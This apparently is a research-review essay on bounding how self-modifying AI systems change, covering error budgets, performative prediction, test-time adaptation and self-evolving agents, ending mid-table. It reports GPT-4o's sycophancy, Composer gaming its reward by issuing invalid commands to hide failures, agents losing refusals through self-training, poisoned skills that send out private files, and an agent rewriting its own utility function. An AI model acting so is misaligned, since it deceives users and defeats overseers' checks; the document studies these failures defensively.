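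These results are strong evidence against methods that protect the largest directions of an alignment update, but weaker evidence that no safety direction exists. Two sets of activations can share their main directions and still differ consistently along a minor one. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless prompts produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The main direction of both sets is (1, 0), so comparing main directions shows complete overlap, even though the second coordinate is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones.

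*Safety at One Shot* (2026) provides evidence for such a compact signal. After fine-tuning on harmful data, a correction confined to 20 directions restored a model's earlier level of safety, reportedly without making it less useful. This may be consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings, since a few directions could be enough to repair safety even if ordinary learning also uses them. Blocking those directions throughout training would then still impair that learning.

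### When the safe direction turns

Springer and colleagues argue that an update that starts perpendicular to the safety directions can still drift into them. Let x be a weight that doesn't affect safety and y one that does, and suppose the loss on the new task is −x − 0.1xy. At (0, 0) the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x. But as x grows, the gradient for y becomes −0.1x, so training raises y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y about 0.05t². If the damage to safety is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage. Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training whenever safety depends on a few sensitive directions, the first gradient is nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the new task's loss bends training towards them.

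They conclude that projection methods offer only temporary protection. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it describes training without projection. In the example, a program that removed the y part of every update would keep y at zero forever. Projection can still fail if the sensitive directions turn during training, as they did in the network with two weights in series. A fixed set would then gradually become outdated. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) uses such a fixed set for guard models, which check whether requests are harmful. It computes the safety directions from the model's activations before fine-tuning and doesn't update them.

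Springer and colleagues measured how far each fine-tuning update extended into the sensitive directions, which doesn't test the t⁴ law directly. When they trained all the weights, this measure mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that didn't, but it failed to flag one set of 100 ordinary instructions that raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70. With LoRA adapters, the measure had no clear relation to damage. Fine-tuning didn't always damage safety, since after LoRA training on mathematics problems or dialogue summaries, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10, practically the same as before.

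## How can limits on single updates add up to a limit on the whole?

In the network with two weights in series, ten steps that each looked harmless reduced the output from 1 to 0. Any limit on single updates can fail this way, because it doesn't restrict the combined effect of a long series of them.

### Small steps in one direction

Suppose an agent draws its actions from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and learning moves the curve's mean. The KL divergence between two such curves is d²/2, where d is the distance between their means. A step of 0.1 therefore produces a divergence of 0.005, which would satisfy almost any limit on a single update. After a hundred steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10 and the divergence from the starting version is 50. If each step instead goes up or down at random, most of the movement cancels out, and the average divergence after a hundred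 steps is 0.5.

The divergences of the single steps add up to 0.5 in both cases, so their sum is a poor measure of total change. Divergence grows with the square of the distance, so keeping the divergence between start and end within 0.5 for any hundred steps would require a cap of 0.00005 per step. That allows steps of only 0.01, and the agent would learn ten times more slowly.

Even a slight bias causes drift that is hard to notice early. If each step has a 55% chance of going up, the average divergence after 100 steps is 1.0, compared with 0.5 for an unbiased walk. After 10,000 steps it is about 5,050, compared with 50.

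A designer can also limit the combined size of all steps, whatever their direction. Wang and colleagues show that capping the sum of a learner's learning rates at M bounds the expected gap between its error on the training examples and its error on new ones. The bound is proportional to M × e^(βM), where β measures how sharply the loss can curve, and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. For β = 1, raising M from 1 to 2 makes the bound 5.4 times as large.

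### Measuring from the last version or from a fixed one

A trust region limits how far one update may move the model from its previous version. The alternative is to measure every version's distance from the same reference model. Suppose the agent's mean starts at 0 and its training score, −½ × (mean − 10)², is highest at 10.

| Rule | Where the mean goes | Divergence from the starting version |
|---|---|---|
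| Divergence of at most 0.005 from the last version | 10, after a hundred steps | 50 |
| Subtract the divergence from the starting version from the score | stops at 5 | 12.5 |
| The same penalty, but each time the mean settles, make the current version the new reference | 5, 7.5, 8.75 and on towards 10 | 12.5, 28, 38 and on towards 50 |
| Divergence of at most 0.5 from the starting version | stops at 1 | 0.5 |

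The trust region affects only how long the mean takes to reach its final value. The fixed penalty limits how far the mean moves, but not to a known distance, because the mean moves further when the score counts for more. If the score counted ten times as much, the mean would stop at 9.1 instead of 5. Only the cap in the last row guarantees a maximum distance from the starting version.

Each reset of the reference removes some of that protection. But if the score is right, 10 is the best setting, and a fixed reference would keep the agent from reaching it. Sengupta cites a similar result for a method that learns from preferences. The method settles on a compromise with a fixed reference, but reaches the true solution when the reference is refreshed. However, if a flaw in the score puts its peak in the wrong place, resetting leads the agent there too. A reset is easiest to justify when the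 new reference has passed the same tests as the original.

### A budget for mistakes

A gate that tests an agent's edits on a limited number of tasks sometimes passes an edit that doesn't help. If an agent tries a hundred useless edits, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The simplest remedy is to share out an adaptation budget of 5%, which allows a hundred tests at 0.05% each, because the chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If nobody knows how many edits there will be, the k-th test can use a level of

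5% / (k × (k + 1)).

The kth test gets 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when added, so the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests are run.

An agent that tests an edit after every task can save time by stopping early when the edit is obviously good. But an ordinary significance test is valid only if the number of tasks doesn't depend on the results. If the agent accepts an edit as soon as the test passes, it will eventually accept even one that changes nothing.

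An e-value remains valid however often it is checked. It works like the bankroll of a gambler who bets that the edit helps. The bankroll starts at 1 and is multiplied after each task by 1 + λX, where X is the new version's score minus the old one's, between −1 and 1, and λ is the fraction of the bankroll staked. If the edit doesn't help, X is at most zero on average, so the expected bankroll never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the bankroll ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A gate can therefore check after every task and accept the edit as soon as the bankroll reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test.

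With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. An edit that wins every task passes a 5% test after 17 tasks. Under the schedule above, it would need 43 wins in a row on the tenth test and 68 on the hundredth, so the evidence required rises slowly. Small improvements are much harder to confirm. If an edit wins 55% of tasks and loses 45%, a typical bankroll slowly shrinks at this stake even though the edit helps. A smaller stake would let it grow, but slowly.

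### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain when noisy tests are the only way to evaluate a learning system. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and a lifetime error budget.

The gate freezes both the current version and the candidate, and sets aside part of the error budget before testing begins. It then compares the two on fresh tasks and adopts the candidate only if the evidence reaches the required level. Failed attempts also use up budget. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the chance of ever adopting an edit that isn't an improvement stays below the total error budget. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will find any improvements, since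 a gate that rejected every candidate would also stay within the limit.

Wu and colleagues first tried the gate on a small problem, choosing how finely a program should divide up a curve to calculate the area under it. An agent that adopted any edit that scored better on eight tasks made at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, it made none, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, using about nine times as many evaluations. But testing each edit separately at 5% also prevented harmful changes, with slightly fewer evaluations. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the eight-task check let no harmful changes through.

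The second simulation ran for 40 rounds and mixed useful, useless and harmful edits. Testing each edit separately at the 5% level let through at least one edit that wasn't an improvement in 3 to 4% of runs, and the error budget reduced this to at most 0.2%. The rate without the budget was far lower than a 5% chance of error on each of a hundred useless edits could produce, because most useless edits failed a preliminary check and the betting test passed only about 1% of the rest. Almost all the mistakes that the budget prevented were edits with no effect, which do little harm.

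The budget also blocked useful edits. When the larger available improvements were worth 0.25, the agent accepted 5.0 useful edits per run, compared with 5.4 under separate tests. When they were worth 0.10, it accepted 0.3, compared with 1.3. By the tenth test, the gate had less than a 5% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.10 from 512 observations. No test at that significance level could have had more than a 15% chance, so a better test would have helped only somewhat.

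Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on an image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, gained 11.7 percentage points on development images. Of 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool, 3,941 favoured the candidate and 954 favoured the old version, so the gate accepted it. The next candidate gained 0.4 points on the development images, but the fresh draws split 401 to 405 and the gate rejected it. The two attempts used two-thirds of the lifetime budget. In the current version of the paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count several gains from earlier experiments as certified, because the recorded evidence doesn't support them.

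A lifetime budget may eventually stop progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test uses at most a fixed number of fresh win-or-lose observations, and the error levels have a finite sum, the agent will almost surely accept only finitely many edits, even if good ones keep coming. The theorem gives no useful estimate of when this happens. An agent could avoid the limit by collecting more evidence for later edits.

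### SEA

Sengupta's SEA (self-evolving agent) combines an error budget with limits on scope. The underlying language model stays frozen. A small "steering adapter" contains the probabilities of choosing among short strategy instructions, such as making the smallest possible change to the code. An editable layer of prompts, tools and memory surrounds the model and adapter. Each round produces a certificate that records the decision and how much of the error budget it used.

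SEA's spending schedule has no fixed end. The k-th test receives a share of the budget proportional to 1/(k × log²(k + 1)), which falls more slowly than 1/(k × (k + 1)) and so leaves more for late edits. Sengupta notes that an obvious choice for the constant in front would spend 1.69 times the budget without any warning.

Sengupta tested the system on 52 real software bugs and compared it with a version that had all the algorithms switched off, to separate their effect from that of the surrounding software. The algorithms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with the model GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with GPT-5.5.

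These results provide little evidence about error budgets. Sengupta left the gate for edits to prompts and step limits out of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for everything else. When Sengupta ran this gate alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no edits, so the agent was effectively the same as the version with the algorithms switched off. Yet it solved 36 tasks, seven more than that version and two more than the full system. Each figure comes from a single run, and this chance difference of seven tasks is larger than either reported gain. Sengupta also leaves open whether the guarantees still hold when an agent's updates change the data that later tests use.

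### How strict should the gate be?

A budget for the chance of making even one mistake may be too strict for an agent whose bad edits are easy to repair. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. Its gate, TRUST, also uses e-values, but later tests use less of the allowance as the agent accepts more updates. A test at the 5% level uses 5% of the allowance when the agent has accepted no updates, and 1% after it has accepted four.

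The experiments compared several gates on question answering and programming, with two language models and 30 rounds of self-improvement. The figures below are averages over six combinations of task and model.

| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that weren't improvements | Largest loss along the way, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| Separate e-value test for each update | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
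| Lifetime error budget, Bernstein test | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| Lifetime error budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The runs with lifetime budgets accepted three updates in total, partly because of the tests they used. With 200 tasks and a 5% budget divided equally over 30 rounds, a Hoeffding test requires an observed gain of more than 25 points. The betting tests that Wu and colleagues now prefer might have accepted more updates.

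Nearly half the updates accepted by the simplest gate weren't improvements, yet its final gain was only about one point below TRUST's. On these tasks, later improvements made up for most of the damage. If a single bad edit could delete a customer's records, later improvements wouldn't help, and a budget for the chance of making any mistake at all makes more sense.

TRUST's formal guarantee also judges updates one at a time, so small losses can add up. In the experiments, an update counted as bad only if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. Five accepted updates that each lowered it by 9 points would therefore satisfy the guarantee, even though the score would fall by 45. In 2021, Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this kind of gradual decline in medical software under the name bio-creep.

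### When the agent outgrows its evidence

Even edits that pass every test can leave an agent unable to learn reliably if they make it flexible enough to fit anything. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree d can change sign at most d times, so they can fit every possible labelling of d + 1 points but not of d + 2. The largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way is its capacity, or VC dimension.

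Suppose the agent raises the degree by one whenever that improves its own measure of success. Each edit may look reasonable, but with 20 training examples, an agent that reaches degree 19 can fit even random labels perfectly, so a perfect score no longer shows that it has learned anything. A cap on the degree prevents this. Changing the training method but not the degree doesn't raise the capacity, because the set of possible rules stays the same.

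Their theorem uses a strong definition of learnability, which requires that some number of examples be enough to get close to the best available rule with high probability, whatever process produces the data. Self-modification preserves learnability if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach together have finite capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A program that contains one fixed rule has a capacity of zero, but if the agent may replace it with any other such program, the combined set can fit anything.

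Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The designer first fixes a family of rules with capacity at most K, and the agent may never leave it. An edit must also reduce the error on n validation examples by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a chosen margin and ε is roughly

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most ten edits.

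A spending schedule makes a separate allowance for repeated testing at each edit, whereas the two-gate rule makes one allowance, in advance, for every rule in the family. The agent can then reuse the same validation data for any number of edits. The required reduction in error depends on the capacity, K. For 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1 in the formula, an edit must reduce the error by about 10 percentage points plus τ if K is 20, and by about 90 percentage points plus τ if K is 2,000.

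The rule would therefore block nearly all progress in a large neural network, whose capacity can be enormous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often learn well anyway, because real data is easier to learn from than the worst case. With unlimited capacity, learning is no longer guaranteed to succeed on every possible source of data, but it may still succeed on a particular one. The proofs also assume that all the data comes independently from one unchanging source, which is seldom true for an agent that keeps learning because its world keeps changing.

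### How large should the budget be?

How much a system needs to change depends on how much its world changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, introduced a measure of this, the variation budget, which caps the total change in the problem over a given period. (An adaptation budget limits the learner, while a variation budget describes the world.)

The same researchers applied a variation budget to slot machines with changing payoffs in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014). In each of T rounds, a player chooses one machine and sees only that machine's payoff. The budget V limits the largest change in any machine's average payoff between consecutive rounds, added up over all rounds. The player's regret is how much less they earn on average than someone who always knows which machine is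 currently best.

One good strategy is to discard everything learned and start again every D rounds. Learning from scratch adds about √D of regret each time, or T/√D in total. Relying on outdated information adds at most about V × D, because a change can go unnoticed for up to D rounds. The two amounts are equal when D is (T/V)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove that no strategy can do substantially better in the worst case. With K machines, the regret also grows as K^(1/3).

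For a million rounds, leaving out constants and the number of machines, the formulas give these figures.

| Total change V | Rounds between restarts | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never restart | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

If even a small, fixed amount of change happens each round, V grows in proportion to T. Regret then does too, so the average regret per round never shrinks to zero, however long the player learns. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that using only recent data, or gradually discounting old data as a forgetting factor does, achieves the same rate as restarting.

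All this assumes that the player knows V in advance. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that, even in a family of problems without noise, a single strategy for every possible amount of change must sometimes do worse than one designed for the true amount. It does worse by a factor that grows as the fourth root of the number of rounds per machine, which is around 10 for 10,000 rounds per machine.

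A fixed lifetime allowance therefore suits a world whose total change is limited. If the world keeps changing, the allowance eventually runs out and somebody has to renew it. Renewing an error budget has the same drawback as resetting a reference, and Wu and colleagues warn that renewal doesn't preserve the original lifetime guarantee. If an agent uses up a new 5% allowance every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one bad edit in 20 years is 64%.

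## What happens when updates change the data the system learns from?

A variation budget describes a world that changes by itself, but a learning system can also change the world it learns from. If a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, the new data partly reflect the model's earlier predictions. A related problem in control engineering occurs in bursting, where a controller that keeps the output steady deprives itself of useful data.

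### When does retraining settle down?

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They use a bank as their example and work out the conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

Suppose a website forecasts attendance at a weekly street market, and a higher forecast attracts more visitors. If the forecast is θ thousand, average attendance is 1 + εθ thousand. Each week the website retrains by setting its forecast to last week's average:

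θ(next) = 1 + εθ.

With ε = 0.5, a forecast that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2, where it is correct because a forecast of 2 thousand people attracts 2 thousand people. With ε = 1.1, each extra thousand in the forecast attracts another 1,100 people, so the forecast goes to 1, 2.1, 3.31 and 4.64 and keeps growing.

The general theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable model if

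ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The shift is the average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The curvature γ is the slowest rate at which the loss's gradient changes as the parameters change. The smoothness constant β is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes with either the parameters or the data. For the market, with a loss of half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1.

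Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is dropped. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), makes the same point. Neural networks usually violate the curvature assumption, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem to make the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

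A rate limit can slow the runaway forecast but can't stop it. If the website moves its forecast only a tenth of the way towards last week's attendance, the forecast still grows without bound at ε = 1.1, but about ten times more slowly, which helps only if somebody notices and intervenes.

A rate limit does help when raising the forecast lowers attendance. Suppose a high forecast makes people stay away to avoid the crowds, so that attendance is 5 − 1.5θ. The correct forecast is again 2. Starting from 1.8, full retraining gives forecasts of 2.3, 1.55 and 2.68, with each error 50% larger than the last. If the website instead moves its forecast 40% of the way to the retrained value each week, it reaches 2 in one step. Both markets fail the theorem's condition, which depends on how strongly the data respond but not on the direction of the response.

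Older data can also damp such swings. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining converges on a broader class of problems if it also uses data collected under earlier models. In the market that pushes back, training on equal shares of the last two weeks' data is enough, but it doesn't help at ε = 1.1.

Leakage can stop the runaway but, as usual, leaves a lasting error. If the website adds 0.1θ² to its loss, the forecast at ε = 1.1 settles at 10 thousand people, but 12 thousand come. Sengupta, who uses the convergence condition in designing SEA, cites a 2023 result by Mandal and colleagues that a strong enough penalty also restores convergence in reinforcement learning.

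A stable model, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged, can have a higher loss than another model. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose, for illustration, that when the model predicts heads with probability p, the true probability is 0.6 + 0.3 × (p − 0.5). Retraining settles at 0.643, which matches the true probability and gives an average squared error of 0.230. Predicting 0.75 makes the true probability 0.675, so the prediction is wrong, but the average squared error falls to 0.225 because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. A system that optimised its loss over the long run could therefore reduce that loss by influencing outcomes instead of predicting them accurately.

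### Models that learn from their own guesses

An image classifier may encounter fog or camera noise that was absent from its training data. Test-time adaptation lets the classifier adjust by updating on the live images. These images have no labels, so the classifier usually uses its own predictions as a guide.

A widely used method called Tent minimises entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives a picture a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and at certainty it is zero. Each update therefore makes the model more confident in the answer it already rates most likely, even when that answer is wrong. A model that answers "cat" to every picture with complete certainty has zero entropy.

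Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested how accurate such methods remain over 7.5 million images, ten times as many as in the earlier benchmark. The images had two kinds of distortion at a time, one fading out as the other grew stronger. A model counted as collapsed if it became less accurate than one that never adapted. The table shows average accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

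| Method | Limit on change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | no change at all | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch normalisation | recalculates only the average and spread of internal signals | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | none | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | restores 0.1% of the weights at every step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | ignores uncertain or repetitive predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
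| EATA | ETA plus a pull towards the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | ETA's loss plus a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The last three rows give the clearest comparison because their learning methods are nearly the same. On medium difficulty, the pull towards the original weights raised accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4%, and full resets raised it to 38.9%. The pull wasn't enough with a vision transformer, a different type of network. There, EATA scored 38.5% on medium difficulty, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%.

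CoTTA restores each weight about once every 1,000 steps on average, as often as RDumb does. But CoTTA never restores all the weights at once, so the network still contains accumulated errors after each restoration. This may help explain why partial restoration did so much worse, although the two methods also learn differently.

The older, shorter benchmark would have missed these failures. On it, CoTTA scored 34.0% and ETA 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model.

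Full resets also discard useful learning. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy right after each reset and argues that no single interval is likely to suit every case. An earlier alternative, from *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023), outperformed RDumb at every reset frequency tested on image streams where the same conditions kept returning.

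Newer methods reset only when something seems wrong. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when the entropy or KL divergence of the predictions indicates harmful drift, which raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points over RDumb at medium difficulty. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes a method that resets when the concentration of predictions on a few classes exceeds its running average. It resets the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to start, and includes more layers if the excess is larger. It then pulls important weights back towards values accumulated during earlier adaptation. The paper reports a 44% improvement over the previous best method at the hardest level, presumably a relative gain, since accuracies there are so low.

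These triggers still depend on the model's own predictions. If a motorway camera records almost nothing but cars, accurate predictions will also concentrate on one class. A small set of labelled images would distinguish this from collapse, but test-time adaptation is meant for situations without labels.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Companies can also train language models on the reactions of their users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

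According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the problem. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

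Before launch, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in the trial too.

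OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

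### A new model every five hours

People at OpenAI reviewed each update before its release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has automated much more of the cycle. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on live use. (Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026.) Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor had earlier used the technique for Tab, its code-completion model.

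In comparison tests with users, the updated model's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. Short update cycles also have a technical advantage, because the training data come from the model being trained or a nearly identical version. Older data would make it easier for training to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

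Jackson and colleagues also report two cases in which Composer exploited flaws in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

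Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but less reassuring for faults that users enjoy, such as flattery. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise its mistake, and a model that changed every five hours would have been updated nine more times by then. How often a system can safely update therefore depends on both how long the tests take to run and how long harm takes to become visible.

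### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent that stores lessons from its work produces much of the material it later learns from. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects safety when agents change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). The table shows results before and after self-modification.

| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
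|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7-billion-parameter coding model, trained on problems it wrote itself | refused to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | 14-billion-parameter version | refused to write malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | completed unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, with strategies from fixing software bugs | refused to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
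| Workflow | AFlow, optimised on programming problems | refused to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The declines were smaller on more general tests. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of safe answers from four self-trained models fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. A drop in refusals can also overstate the harm. In the memory test, refusals fell by 45 points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

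The optimised workflow produced three answers and combined them into one, which looked harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed answers. When one attempt at a malicious program contained working communication with an attacker's server and another only printed a simulation, that step selected the working version.

To test how agents handle tools, Shao and colleagues gave them two similar tasks in a row, the second of which was security-sensitive. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the 25 cases. In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Even the best model refused only 7.3% of the time. Neither test compared the agents with an earlier version, so the results show that agents handle tools carelessly but not that their safety declines.

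Safety also declined at different speeds. In models that trained their own weights, it fell gradually over 200 steps. In a simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory, safety was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. A rate limit might give people time to notice a gradual decline, but offers little protection if one memory can change the agent's behaviour.

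### Harm from harmless experience

An agent can become less safe even when its memories contain nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect experience only from benign tasks, without changing the models' weights. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On one web-browsing test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

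Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the memories, which mostly describe how to complete tasks and rarely when to refuse. The longer prompt wasn't the main cause. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with memories it had kept adding to while working through benign tasks, and 38% when the researchers replaced those memories with extra instructions of the same length. Retrieving more memories made the problem worse, and no model recovered its original level of safety as it gained experience.

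Part of the increase reflects greater competence. In some cases, the memories helped an agent format commands correctly, so it completed a harmful task it had previously failed. This accounted for 5% of the newly unsafe cases for GPT-4o on the browsing test, but 39% for Claude on a test with household tasks. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the danger, but also made agents refuse harmless ones.

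Attackers can also supply the experience a system learns from. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists attacks that poison an agent's memory or plant an entry that lies dormant. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues tested agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills. In their example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks for the standard set-up, and the agent sends out the files again.

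The researchers alternated malicious and benign tasks, then gave the agent three benign tasks in a new session that kept only its saved skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. In two combinations the researchers examined more closely, three malicious tasks raised the average rate of harm from 16% to 35%. Six more raised it only to 41%, so a limit on the number of malicious tasks the agent learns from would have to be very low to help.

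Most of the available repairs work only partly. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.8%, still short of its original 64.0%. Telling the memory-based agent to treat past experience as reference material raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Explicitly instructing one model to check outside software for danger had a larger effect, raising its refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%.

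Mao and colleagues compared several defences on one agent, OpenClaw. Their own defence, SafeEvolve, checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent uses it. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries to preserve more of each skill's useful content. The figures are averages over two learning methods.

| Defence | Harm in the new session | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
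| Select skills for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but also completed the fewest benign tasks. The last three rows differ very little in harm, with seven, six and eight harmful outcomes in 150 tasks. SafeEvolve had a clearer advantage in how often the agent retrieved an unsafe skill, which happened in 13 of those tasks, compared with 37 under SecureClaw. Retrieving such a skill often did no harm in these tests, but could do harm in a different task.

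## What if the agent can change its own limits?

SafeEvolve checks an agent's skills, but an agent that can edit its own code might edit the check too. Most of the limits described so far are numbers or lines of code. Leakage is a term in an update rule, a gate is a program, and an error budget is a counter in a file. These limits hold only if the agent can't change them or chooses not to.

### Would an agent change its own goals?

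The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will try to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true. At every step in their model, the agent chooses what to do in the world and which program or goals will govern its next choice. It can change itself in any way at any time. Its goals are represented by a utility function that scores each step from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ makes each step count for less than the one before.

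In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a steady score of s per move is worth s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s. The agent expects to score 0.6 per move if it plays properly. With the new function it would have no reason to play well, and would score 0.1 per move by the original function. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

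| How the agent values the future | Leaving its goals alone | Using the bug |
|---|---|---|
| By the goals it will have then ("hedonistic") | 6 | 10 |
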